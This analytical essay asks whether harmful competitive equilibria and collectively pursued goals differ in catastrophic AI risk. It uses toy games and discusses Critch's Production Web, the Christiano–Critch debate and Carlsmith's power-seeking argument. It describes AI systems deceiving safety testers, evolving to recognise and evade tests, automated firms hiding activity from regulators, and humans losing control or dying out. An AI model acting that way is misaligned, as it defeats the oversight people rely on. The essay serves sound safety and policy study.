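# Harmful Equilibria and Collective Goals: Whether the Difference Matters for Catastrophic AI Risk

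## Equilibria, collective goals and the ways the difference could matter

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future away from humans. Much of the writing about it imagines a single AI system with bad aims, but some concerns groups of AI systems, or of the firms and states that build and run them. A group can keep the world in a harmful condition because competition keeps pushing its members back there, even though none of them wants that condition, or because the group has that condition as its goal and works to maintain it. People who think about AI safety disagree about whether this difference matters in practice, and a small game makes the disagreement easier to follow.

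### Five developers

Five companies build AI systems. In each round every company chooses to be careful, which means testing a system before release, or hasty, which means skipping the tests. Haste earns its chooser 3, say from reaching customers first. It also costs every developer 1, the chooser included, because untested systems damage a market they all share. The companies choose at the same time, and each looks only at its payoff in the current round. (Companies with long memories could threaten one another into carefulness. The game leaves that out.)

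Suppose *k* of the other four developers are hasty. A careful developer then gets −*k*, and a hasty one gets 3 − (*k* + 1) = 2 − *k*.

| Other developers who are hasty | Payoff for being careful | Payoff for being hasty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |

In every row, a developer gains 2 by switching to haste, so it doesn't need to guess what the others will do. All five choose haste and end up with −2 each, though each would have had 0 if all had been careful. Each hasty choice gives 3 units to the developer who makes it and takes 5 from the group, 4 of them from the other developers.

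All-hasty is a Nash *equilibrium*, a state in which no participant gains by changing its own conduct while the others keep theirs. This definition matches the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The five-developer game is a prisoner's dilemma with extra players, and the players need not be selfish. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people who rationally pursue any goals, including charitable ones, may each achieve less than if they had not done so.

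Writers on AI safety often call such a competition a multipolar trap, or "Moloch", a name from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Each party must sacrifice something they all value or lose to those who sacrifice it. Ruby and Ravid, in *Moloch*, give the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with colleagues doing the same. The scientists all end up with less time for science and no more grant money than before.

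A small change in one player's behaviour can permanently move a game away from an equilibrium. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of two people who choose between opera and football and get nothing if they go to different places. The first gets 2 if both go to the opera and 1 if both go to football, and for the second the numbers are reversed. In one of the game's three equilibria, both choose at random, with the first picking opera two times in three and the second one time in three. If the second becomes slightly more likely to pick opera, the first does best by always going there, and the second then does best by following, so the pair never returns to the random mixture.

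All-hasty is more stable than that. Suppose a court orders one developer to be careful for one round. That developer gets −4, and its four rivals get −1 each. When the order lapses, haste again yields 2 more than care, so the developer returns to haste. If the court instead made all five careful for a round, they would all get higher payoffs in that round but would still return to haste afterwards. A *self-restoring outcome* is one that returns after a disturbance, whatever brings it back.

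### The same five with a joint aim

In a second version of the story, with the same payoffs, the five developers meet, agree that everyone should stay hasty, and commit to keeping it that way. Each developer receives 2 less per round than if all were careful, so they must want this outcome for some reason that the payoffs don't include. Perhaps they believe that rapid progress is worth the damage.

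An observer who records choices and payoffs each round gets the same record as before, five hasty choices with a payoff of −2 each. As long as nothing disturbs the five developers, further observation won't show which of the two stories is true. Even the one-round court order may not help, since in both stories the developer returns to haste when the order lapses.

*Shared Agency*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case with the same structure from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece in the park. Only the dancers are doing something together. Searle located the difference in what the participants intend, since each dancer runs as part of something that *we* are doing and the people escaping the rain do not.

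Intentions are hard to see, but they affect what people would do if circumstances changed. If the rain stopped halfway, the picnickers would slow to a walk, but the dancers would keep running. Jørgensen and colleagues build a formal account of collective agency on the more general idea that attributing a goal to something requires considering what it would have done in other circumstances. For the five developers, the test would be how they acted under a new rule that removed the advantage of haste.

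A *collective goal* is an outcome that a group represents and chooses its joint actions to bring about or maintain. The definition draws most on *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, which treats a group as an agent when it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. As Jørgensen and colleagues summarize it, such a group can exist even if its members don't share beliefs or desires. A group with a collective goal is an *outcome-representing collective*. The representation may lie in a written plan, a leader, a stream of shared messages or a decision procedure.

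So not every member of a group has to share its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the hypothetical example of a graduate student whose rocket research the United States funds in order to win the space race. The student wants a career and a mortgage and doesn't care about the Soviet Union, but still does some of the work toward the country's goal. An AI agent that handles one step of a larger plan could be in the same position.

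Some accounts of acting together require more of the members. The philosopher Michael Bratman requires each participant to intend the joint activity and to intend that their plans for it fit together. Plans that fit only by luck don't qualify, because the participants must be disposed to repair the fit when it breaks. If a new rule blocks one developer's part in a joint plan, the other participants therefore have a reason to rearrange their own parts that separate competitors would not have.

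### Outcomes nobody aimed at

The term "equilibrium" describes whether anyone gains by moving, not how the participants got there. Philosophers describe that process with Adam Smith's image of the invisible hand, which Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed in *Invisible-hand explanations* (1978). According to *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren 1987), the main kind of invisible-hand mechanism in her account combines the dispersed actions of individuals into an overall pattern that they neither foresee nor intend.

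Her most detailed example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Seventy people, 35 white and 35 black, occupy a line of houses in random order. Each wants only that their own colour not be in the minority among their own house and the four on each side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest spot that meets this condition. After two rounds of moving, everyone is content and the line consists of six segregated clusters, although nobody was trying to bring about segregation.

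The "neither foresee" condition is a problem, particularly for AI, because a developer can see where a race is heading and join it anyway. Curren already thought the condition too strict, since a trader in a competitive market may foresee the price of beets, or even try to influence it, without having the power to affect it. Tieffenbach (2013) goes further in *Invisible-hand explanations*. People may know what their choices add up to without choosing for that reason, just as a doctor can know that a treatment will lead to a patient's death without intending the death. She even allows them to act with a view to the outcome, provided that they regard it as the sum of their separate actions and not as something they do together.

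The definition that suits the AI case is slightly less demanding than hers. An *invisible-hand outcome* is a pattern produced by many separate choices, none of which aimed at it, even if it was foreseen. This leaves an awkward case between invisible-hand outcomes and collective goals, where each of the five developers privately wants everyone to stay hasty but never coordinates with the rest. Five private aims don't make a collective goal, though each developer might resist a countermeasure on its own. Searle's business graduates are a benign example of the same structure. Each pursues profit in order to help humanity, as Smith's theory recommends, but they aren't acting together.

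Curren also distinguishes explaining how a pattern arose from explaining what keeps it going, much as the history of an engine's assembly doesn't explain how the engine runs. A hasty race could begin with nobody aiming at it and later acquire defenders who organise to protect it. It could also outlast any particular developer. Suppose one company refuses on principle to return to haste, stays at −4, and goes out of business, and a hasty newcomer takes its place. All-hasty then returns without any company changing its mind. Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, separates the aggregative model of the invisible hand from an evolutionary one, and the company's replacement fits the evolutionary model.

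### Catastrophe, and four things "matters" can mean

A loss of 2 a round is unpleasant but not catastrophic, and most multipolar traps are about that serious. *Catastrophe* here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes a worry close to the second part of this definition, that AI agents will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. In the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, people lose control of an automated economy and later die out, and no single agent is the cause.

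Suppose that each all-hasty round of the game carries some chance of an irreversible accident, and that no developer's own haste shifts that chance enough to change its choice. If the chance is 1% per round, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total over fifty rounds is about 40%. Self-restoring outcomes matter here because the equilibrium keeps repeating a risk that is small in any one round. A remedy has to arrive before the accident, because after extinction nobody is left to redirect anything. Any comparison of remedies therefore concerns those earlier rounds.

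"Does it matter whether the group has a goal?" runs together four questions, and the answers need not agree.

One way the difference could matter is in how bad the outcome is. In the game, a harmful equilibrium and a collective goal lead to equally bad outcomes because the payoffs are the same. Outside the game, one might be worse than the other, since competition tends to do harm only where somebody benefits from it, while a collective could aim at something that benefits nobody. If both end in extinction, though, they are equally bad.

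How likely a harmful outcome is depends on what produces it. An equilibrium requires only the right payoffs, so five companies can reach one without ever communicating. A collective goal also requires a representation that steers the members, so it should be rarer, though it is hard to guess how much rarer among AI systems. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that simple AI agents might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has individually.

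The difference could also affect how early anyone can detect the danger. Testing agents one at a time can miss both a harmful equilibrium and a collective goal. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites evidence that populations of interacting agents develop strong collective biases even when the individual agents are unbiased, and concludes that collective behaviour can't be reliably inferred from the individuals alone. However, an analyst who knows the payoffs can predict the all-hasty equilibrium before the first round, and the competitors in it have no joint plan to hide. A group with a collective goal may leave plans and messages that an investigator could find, but its members may have reason to hide them.

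Finally, the difference could affect what would stop the harm. Replacing one hasty developer does nothing to an equilibrium, because the newcomer faces the same payoffs, whereas a collective that depends on its leader might fall apart without them. But an equilibrium can be hard to change even if nobody defends it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which discusses markets populated by AI agents, points out that steering such a system away from bad equilibria takes coordination among many individuals, which is difficult to arrange. In Critch's essay, a group is walking to a restaurant, and talking everyone out of the trip can be easier than talking one person out of it. The example is meant to illustrate a process that continues whoever carries out its steps, but the walkers also share an aim, so this kind of robustness is compatible with either an equilibrium or a collective goal.

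The argument that the difference doesn't matter, which draws on Critch's essay, is that an outcome endangers people because it keeps coming back, and competition can bring it back as reliably as a plan can. On this view, a robust hostile outcome is as dangerous when no agent pursues it as when one does.

The opposing argument starts from the premise in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force, and applies it to groups. On this view, a collective that represents its outcome can notice a countermeasure and search for a way round it, while separate competitors respond only to the payoffs they face. Policy can therefore redirect an equilibrium more easily than it can redirect such a collective.

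Both sides can accept that the two outcomes are equally bad once they occur. They disagree about what "robust" means. The all-hasty equilibrium withstands any temporary change in what the developers do, as the court order showed. It might not withstand a lasting change in the payoff from haste, and the first argument holds only if competition is robust in that sense too.

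## The argument that a hostile outcome is as dangerous when nothing pursues it

The argument that the difference doesn't matter comes down to four premises, though its defenders don't set them out this way:

1. The harm an outcome does depends on what the outcome is, and not on whether anyone or anything represents it.
2. Robustness is what defeats intervention. A harmful outcome is hard to stop because it comes back when people interfere with it.
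3. Competition can make an outcome robust in this way.
4. Competition among advanced AI systems could settle on an outcome that people can't survive or can't control.

If all four premises hold, an AI economy that uses up the air while its companies compete is as dangerous as one whose machines have agreed to suffocate everyone. The first premise needs little defence, since people suffocate either way. The other three are less certain, partly because "robust" can mean several things and partly because it's unclear why AI systems that serve their owners would let those owners die.

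### Moloch and the fish farms

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) asks who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. His answer, taken from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, is Moloch, the ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. Alexander doesn't believe Moloch exists, but he thinks that picturing the system as an agent brings out the "degree to which the system isn't an agent", because it contains only people responding to incentives.

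His central example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if nobody filters, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, they all earn $700. But a farmer who then disconnects his filter earns $999 while the rest earn $699. The others notice and disconnect theirs too, until the lake is as dirty as it was without filters. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long and mostly critical reply, repeats these figures.

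A farmer who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra pollution, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. The other farms lose $999 between them. This has the same structure as the five-developer game, with filters in place of safety tests.

Alexander gives fourteen such cases, which Zvi describes as "bad equilibria" in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. According to Alexander, they all follow the pattern of a multipolar trap, in which competitors sacrifice something they value and none ends up ahead.

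His examples differ more than this pattern suggests. Before he lists the fourteen cases, he describes an imaginary country that requires everybody to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to join in killing anyone who skips the shocks, criticises the rule or refuses to help with the killing. All the citizens hate this, but each complies because they expect the others to enforce it. Nintil suggests that they could escape if somebody complained over dinner to relatives, who wouldn't kill one of their own. The relatives would admit that they feel the same, and the admission would spread from household to household until nobody expected enforcement.

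That could work for the citizens, because once they stop expecting punishment, none of them gains by going back to the shocks. It would not help the fish farmers. Even if they all admitted to one another that they hate the pollution, each would still be $299 a month better off without a filter, so they need a different payoff.

Nintil also thinks that Alexander assumes people are 100% selfish, and that assuming 95% would remove most of the pessimism. Taken literally, 95% selfishness would still leave the lake polluted. A farmer who valued a neighbour's dollar at five cents would count the $999 loss to the others as about $50, well short of the $299 he gains by polluting. Nintil's other remedies are more promising. People usually face the same competitors repeatedly, and they have norms and courts. Nintil cites evidence that countries have not raced to the bottom on pollution or environmental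 certification, though there is some evidence of a race in labour regulation. So payoffs that favour a harmful outcome needn't produce it, which is a problem for any argument that infers catastrophe from the payoffs alone.

Some of the fourteen cases may not be traps. Alexander says he knows of nobody who defends corporate subsidies on principle, yet the American government spends around $100 billion a year on them. Nintil answers that the corporations and their employees want them. Subsidies are therefore a poor example of an outcome that nothing pursues, since their beneficiaries lobby for them.

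*Meditations on Mot* raises a different objection in a dialogue that invents a second demon, Mot, to blame for lack of technology. One speaker protests that no force is holding technology back, because science is just hard. The other asks why the same reply doesn't apply to Moloch, since lack of coordination is also only a lack. This seems a fair warning against treating "Moloch" as an explanation in itself. The fish farm example still holds, because the $299 gain explains why the lake gets dirty again after somebody cleans it. Anyone who claims that competition will restore some outcome among AI systems similarly needs to explain who gains by restoring it.

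Alexander has a reason to expect technology to make these traps worse. One limit on competition today is that companies have to please people to win. If a coffee plantation in Ethiopia lets its coffee get too bad, Americans will stop buying it, and if it lets wages fall too far, Ethiopians will stop working there. If somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to please the workers. If robots can do every job better, most people have nothing to offer as employees and therefore little to spend as customers. This gives the fourth premise a mechanism in which no machine is hostile to anyone.

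He doesn't expect local rules to help much. A country that restrains its own companies still faces foreign armies and competitors that aren't restrained in the same way. His solution is a superintelligent AI with human values, a "Gardener" powerful enough to end the competition everywhere.

### Processes that run whoever carries them out

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* makes a similar case without invoking a demon. Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and different people can be in front at different times.

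The essay consists mostly of stories. In the first version of the "Production Web", software companies sell an assistant that recommends more profitable business decisions, and managers find that it can run their staff without their involvement. Companies that hold back from automating fall behind. The most automated companies trade materials, construction and utilities with one another until they need nothing from companies outside the web. One of them also develops software that does engineering. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have received generous retirement packages.

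Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can make a legal case against the companies. The companies switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators without a paper trail, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time people are sure something is wrong, nobody can shut the facilities down, because they are too well defended and too many people depend on them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out.

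In Critch's second version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Humans still die out in both. In a separate pair of stories, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's detection system malfunctions and everyone dies, whether a computer launches the weapons or human officers do so under standing orders.

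Critch chose how these stories end, so they can't show that automation would end this way, but they do illustrate what he means by a process that doesn't depend on which agents carry it out. He describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the world "on track" towards faster production and eliminates slower producers, including humans. The loop leads to the same outcome whatever order the jobs disappear in.

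Critch declines to call such processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it's worth. For readers who want to anyway, he informally defines a process running on several agents as an agent itself if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep functioning when somebody interferes with one of them. By that definition, the lake full of fish farms comes close to being an agent, though nothing in it represents a dirty lake as a goal. The definition requires robustness but not goals, so his decision not to use it seems right.

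### What "robust" can mean

A harmful equilibrium withstands the loss of a participant more easily than any other kind of interference, because the replacement faces the same payoffs. The Production Web stories are mainly about this kind of robustness. They explain why shutting down one AI company, or aligning one AI system (getting it to do what its users want), might achieve little.

A process can also survive a brief shock, as it does when something distracts one of the walkers. The five developers' haste likewise survived the one-round court order.

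A harmful equilibrium survives a deliberate and lasting change of rules much less easily. Suppose a regulator permanently fines each of the five developers for every hasty round. Without a fine, haste is worth 2 more than care. A fine of 1 still leaves haste worth 1 more, so all five stay hasty and each loses 1 more per round. With a fine of 3, care is worth 1 more than haste whatever the others do, so all five become careful. Nobody pays the fine, and each gets 0 instead of −2. On the lake, any reliable fine above $299 a month has the same effect.

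Policy mostly works by changing rules, so the second premise needs this kind of robustness. Critch's walkers and his changes of cast establish only the other two kinds. In his own remedies, Critch even assumes that new rules can work. He proposes reducing competitive pressure to a "more tolerable level" and giving companies more cooperative ways to interact. He calls avoiding unsafe processes a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules under which people's separate choices lead to a desired result. He also thinks that the problems in his stories are tractable and that some robust processes would protect people. So, as the argument stands, "robust" has a stronger meaning in the explanation of why intervention fails than in the evidence that competition is robust.

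It has a better reply available in the third Production Web story. In that story, when governments try to control the companies, some countries adopt looser rules and boom as the companies move in. Stricter countries then loosen their rules or fall behind.

The five-developer game can represent this too, if each developer is in a different country and each government decides whether its developer will be careful and cares only about that developer's payoff. The governments then face the same payoffs that the developers did, so all five choose haste. A fine would still work, but somebody would have to impose it on governments. Alexander raises the same problem when he worries about countries that restrain only themselves.

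I think this is the best argument that competition can survive a change of rules, but it depends on the rule-makers being as unable to stop competing as the companies are.

Governments can sign treaties, monitor one another and retaliate for years, but the one-round game allows none of this. In the story, they have also waited too long and can't close the companies down without a civil war. This implies that people have lost the means to change the rules, which writers on AI now call gradual disempowerment. That is a further claim than that competition is robust.

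In a faster version of the Production Web, opposition fails for a different reason. The companies are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), here meaning software that makes deals and earns digital money without human managers. Some run anonymous news sites that present the new economy favourably. One builds free houses on a huge scale, and homeowners whose property loses value receive cars and yachts to deter them from seeking regulation. Other DAOs subsidise the housing because it improves the public's opinion of DAOs.

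None of these DAOs wants humans to die out, but they anticipate countermeasures and act to prevent them, sometimes for one another's benefit. The outcome in this story is robust to new rules because capable agents are working to keep the rules from changing. The story therefore can't show that competition would be equally robust if no agents were doing this.

### Who gets the proceeds?

The strongest objections to the fourth premise came in the comments under Critch's essay, where several AI safety researchers argued that his stories depended on a failure he hadn't acknowledged. Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the management assistants and DAOs in the stories were not aligned with their users. Paul Christiano made the same argument in more detail.

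Christiano accepted that competition makes companies produce and reinvest a great deal, but he didn't see how that determined what anyone does with the proceeds. In his view, a company that serves its shareholders can automate, trade and grow as fast as its rivals and still give its shareholders the results. If food or oxygen ran short, they would want the company to secure those too. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board while there was still time to act.

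He saw two ways for the AI systems to end up valuing production for its own sake. People who wanted production only as a means might have delegated to systems that valued it as an end, which would be an ordinary alignment failure. Or there might be a new "distributed consequentialism", in which no single company or machine had the tendency to choose actions for their results, but the system as a whole did. Critch hadn't described what that would be like or how it would come about.

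Critch answered that the stories were about a failure to bargain. In his version, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first. It warns that its decisions will fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but the boards never reach an agreement. No single decision is a betrayal, and each board has approved every step.

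To Christiano, a system that satisfies its owners with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned". He pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero. The comparison works only if the small failures multiply and nobody corrects them. The meetings were meant to correct them, so a lot depends on how burdensome the meetings are.

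Another commenter suspected that the real disagreement was over how much work it takes to check an AI company's aims. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, then a company that skips the check may be only slightly misaligned, and a rule requiring everyone to check would add little work. If checking takes a large share of the effort spent training the system, then boards that skip it are skipping most of the work of alignment. Neither Critch nor Christiano offered an estimate.

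### What human values cost

Christiano also doubted that companies would gain much by neglecting human values. He gave the example of an owner who saves 95% of income while the average is 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. The owner is still thousands of times richer than at the start.

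Under the same assumption, an owner who spent half its income on its values and reinvested the rest would end up about 100 times richer but with about 1% of its original share. That would be fine for most goods, but the supply of farmland and fresh water doesn't grow with the economy, so an owner with a tiny share could lose them to richer bidders. Those are the resources that run out in Critch's stories. A small share is also harder to defend against theft or attack. Christiano named insecure property rights and war as the most obvious ways for competition to do harm, and thought people should be discussing treaties that might prevent them.

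Critch agreed that keeping humans alive would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficient business develops within the first, too gradually to alarm the leaders of either culture. It makes the first culture richer and more threatening, so the second allows a similar subculture to develop. Each step looks sensible to the people taking it, and in the end neither culture controls its own economy.

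Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would do better than people who care about human flourishing but invest just as heavily. Critch replied that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to invest in the efficient subculture or copy it. Its members could coordinate because they would share values, and they would have an incentive to mislead everyone else about where things were heading. He drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, that groups with unified values may outcompete groups with mixed ones.

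This is a different kind of explanation from the one in the essay. Companies that compete for profit don't share a goal of maximising production, and Christiano asked for a concrete case in which they would act as if they did. If the United States and China each had an industry making widgets, why would the two industries cooperate better than the two countries do? An American company that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would lose money, and competition would weed it out. Critch suggested that highly automated companies might be better at striking deals that benefit both sides, but he didn't supply the mechanism Christiano had asked for, and said he would try to work out the main confusions in a later post.

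If Critch's answer is right, the example gives weaker support to the essay's claim that a hostile outcome doesn't require a collective goal. Groups that share an aim, coordinate to achieve it and deceive those who might object look much more like collectives with a goal than like fish farmers.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that the major powers would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about two-fifths of the world economy, and he put their share of AI and computing higher still. They already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. He thought they could probably agree to stop if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them that they were about to die. He compared this more to avoiding nuclear war than to the slow bargaining over climate change. Another commenter objected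 that loyal advisers might be bad at judging military threats and lead both sides into a war. Shulman thought an AI system trusted with nuclear weapons would probably be better at forecasting than that.

Critch and Shulman disagreed about how likely these outcomes were. Critch thought there was at least a 10% chance that, this century, competition between two or more cultures would erode their control over their technology until humans died out involuntarily, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single agent. Shulman thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but probably wouldn't. He also accepted that competition was the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems so much freedom.

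Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for an alignment newsletter, thought that Critch's stories needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either one would make them much less plausible. Critch agreed. Competition can therefore contribute to a catastrophe that nobody wants, but in his stories this happens only if AI systems have already stopped doing quite what their owners intended. Shah and Critch did not settle how far the systems would have to drift for competition to lead to catastrophe.

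## The argument that a collective with a goal defeats countermeasures

A reliable fine would clean up Alexander's lake, whereas the automated companies in the faster version of Critch's Production Web work to stop anyone from making such rules. The argument that a collective goal matters rests on this kind of contrast:

1. A group that represents its outcome can foresee a countermeasure, search for another way to the same outcome, hide what it is doing, and have its members bear costs for the group's sake.
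2. An equilibrium involves none of this. After a change of rules, each participant does whatever now pays best, and the group settles wherever those choices lead.
3. What usually defeats a countermeasure is *adaptation*, a change of behaviour that brings the harmful outcome back in whole or part.

If these premises are true, policy should work better on harmful equilibria than on collectives that want the harm. But the second premise is too strong. Competitors in an equilibrium can also foresee countermeasures, search for ways around them and hide what they are doing, each acting for itself. Adding rules to the five-developer game shows how much they can achieve this way, and what they can't do without a shared aim.

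### Hazards that fight back

Carlsmith makes a version of this argument about AI systems in general. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but "isn't trying to not get cleaned up". An AI system that wanted power would be trying to undermine the people who wanted to stop it, and it might be more intelligent than they are. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he gives the plainer example of a plane, which crashes and then just sits there.

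This is why he concentrates on systems that seek power, meaning resources and influence that help with almost any objective. Other AI systems might do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they won't fight to keep that power when people intervene. So he finds it much harder to see how the problem could grow to threaten everyone before people noticed and corrected it.

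The opposition Carlsmith describes could begin before anyone uses the system. If the system would achieve more of its objectives by passing a safety test, it has a reason to deceive the testers. If it is better at deceiving them than they are at detecting deception, a good result is weak evidence of what it will do later. Engineers don't have this problem with bridges, and Carlsmith suggests computer security as the nearest comparison. He also expects systems that predict consequences better to make fewer of the mistakes that would expose them, although detection may improve too.

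Carlsmith's argument can apply to groups, because he allows that a planner might consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans by itself. But a harmful equilibrium among AI companies still differs from nuclear contamination, because it involves agents who plan, hire lawyers and read the regulations. Separate competitors fit neither side of Carlsmith's contrast between an adversary and an inert hazard.

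He thinks pathogens and computer viruses are closer to power-seeking AI than contamination is, though they lack its agency and intelligence. He also compares misaligned AI to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads. A virus doesn't plan, so this comparison points to a different danger, that some mistakes grow while people are trying to correct them. An equilibrium could also grow in this way without opposing anyone.

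*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, applies the contrast to competition by discussing the worry that people will lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, without anyone seizing power. In a takeover, powerful AI systems or people push for the outcome, so resistance may fail. Gradual disempowerment is slower, and in the usual version nobody sabotages the response. People could learn about the problem as it developed and use AI to help with it, so the notes suggest leaving most of the work until then. The notes also share Shulman's expectation that the leading powers will be able to cooperate.

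The same notes then try to make the strongest case for worrying, in which attempts at correction meet plenty of resistance. People buy AI products that flatter them and play down the danger. They adopt ideologies that justify what they are already doing, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. Companies sell them what they want. Correction fails in this scenario even though nobody plans to defeat it.

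### A fine, and a way round it

The game and the rules and numbers that follow are invented. Without any rule, each of the five developers gains 2 by being hasty, so all five are hasty and each ends the round with −2.

Suppose a regulator fines hasty developers 5 and catches each with probability 0.5. A hasty developer then pays an average of 2.5 in fines, more than the 2 it gains from haste. As with the certain fine of 3, all five become careful and end up better off, so they should welcome the rule even though it threatens each of them. The second premise holds so far.

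Now suppose that a developer can hide its skipped tests. Hiding them costs 0.5 a round and lowers the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.1. With a fine of 5, the expected fine is then 0.5 a round. Concealment and the expected fine together cost the developer 1 a round, so haste still leaves it 1 better off than care.

| What the developer does | Average cost of fines and hiding | Gain over being careful |
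|---|---|---|
| Haste with no rule | 0 | 2 |
| Open haste, fine of 5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Hidden haste, fine of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden haste, fine of 20 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

With the fine at 5, all five developers hide their haste and each ends with 2 − 4 − 1 = −3. This is worse than having no rule, because the damage returns and the developers also pay for fines and concealment. They would all prefer that nobody could hide, but each gains by hiding while it is possible.

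The developers adapted without a collective goal. Each foresaw the inspection, looked for another way to make its profit and concealed what it was doing. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives a similar example about one person, Bob, whose incentives not to steal from a company's bank account might change if he were better at avoiding detection. Carlsmith concludes that anyone who relies on incentives to control AI needs monitoring and enforcement that improve as the AI does.

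The regulator can respond by raising the fine. Hidden haste costs 0.5 plus a tenth of the fine, so any fine above 15 makes it cost more than the 2 it gains, and all five developers become careful again. Alternatively, the regulator can keep the fine at 5 and detect hidden haste more than 30% of the time. Better inspection may be the only choice if the developers aren't rich. A company with assets of only 12 can't lose more than 12, so a fine above that won't deter it any further. To deter that company, the regulator has to raise detection from 10% to more than 12.5%.

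Adaptation doesn't require foresight. Carlsmith recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast his simulated organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying while they were in it. Ofria randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms then evolved to copy faster only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

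None of those organisms had to represent what Ofria was doing. He deleted the ones he caught, and the rest reproduced. Competition between companies could work the same way if firms tried concealment methods more or less at random and inspectors closed the firms whose methods failed. Carlsmith offers the episode as a rudimentary case of deceiving a test, but it is also evidence against the idea that hazards without a goal are passive.

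A shared aim does make hiding easier in one respect. In the original game, each hasty rival lowers a developer's payoff by 1, so a developer that knows about a rival's hidden haste has a reason to report it. If such reports raise detection above 30%, the fine of 5 deters haste again without extra inspectors. Members of a collective that wants everyone to be hasty would keep quiet, and might teach one another how to hide. A regulator who gets no reports from competitors therefore has some evidence of a shared aim, though the competitors may simply know little about one another.

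### Costs that only a group would bear

Suppose the regulator sets the fine at 20. Hidden haste now costs 2.5, so five separate developers are careful and each gets 0. The rule's one remaining weakness is that lobbyists can have it repealed, and keep it repealed, for 12 a round.

Developers in the trap don't want the rule repealed, because repeal would return them to all-hasty and lower each developer's payoff from 0 to −2. They wouldn't pay for repeal, and the five together would be willing to spend up to 10 a round to protect the rule.

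A collective with the opposite preference might value all-hasty at 20 a round more than all-careful, even after subtracting the 10 that its members lose in payoffs. It would pay the lobbyists 12 to get the rule repealed and come out 8 ahead. Keeping the rule and having all five members hide their haste would cost 12.5, and defying it openly would cost 50 in fines. Repeal is the cheapest option, and a higher fine wouldn't change its cost.

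The regulator would need a fine above 35 to make evasion too expensive for this collective, compared with 15 for separate developers. Even then, the collective would pay for repeal, so the regulator would also have to make repeal cost more than 20, for example by putting the rule in a treaty that several governments must agree to change.

To resist policy as a collective does, the members must coordinate as well as want the same thing. Suppose each developer privately values all-hasty at 4 more than all-careful, but they never coordinate. Repeal is worth 20 to the five of them together, just as it was to the collective. But none of them will spend 12 to gain 4, and each would like the others to pay, so without an agreement nobody funds the repeal. Five private aims that don't amount to a collective goal, the awkward case from the beginning, therefore resist policy much less than a collective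 does.

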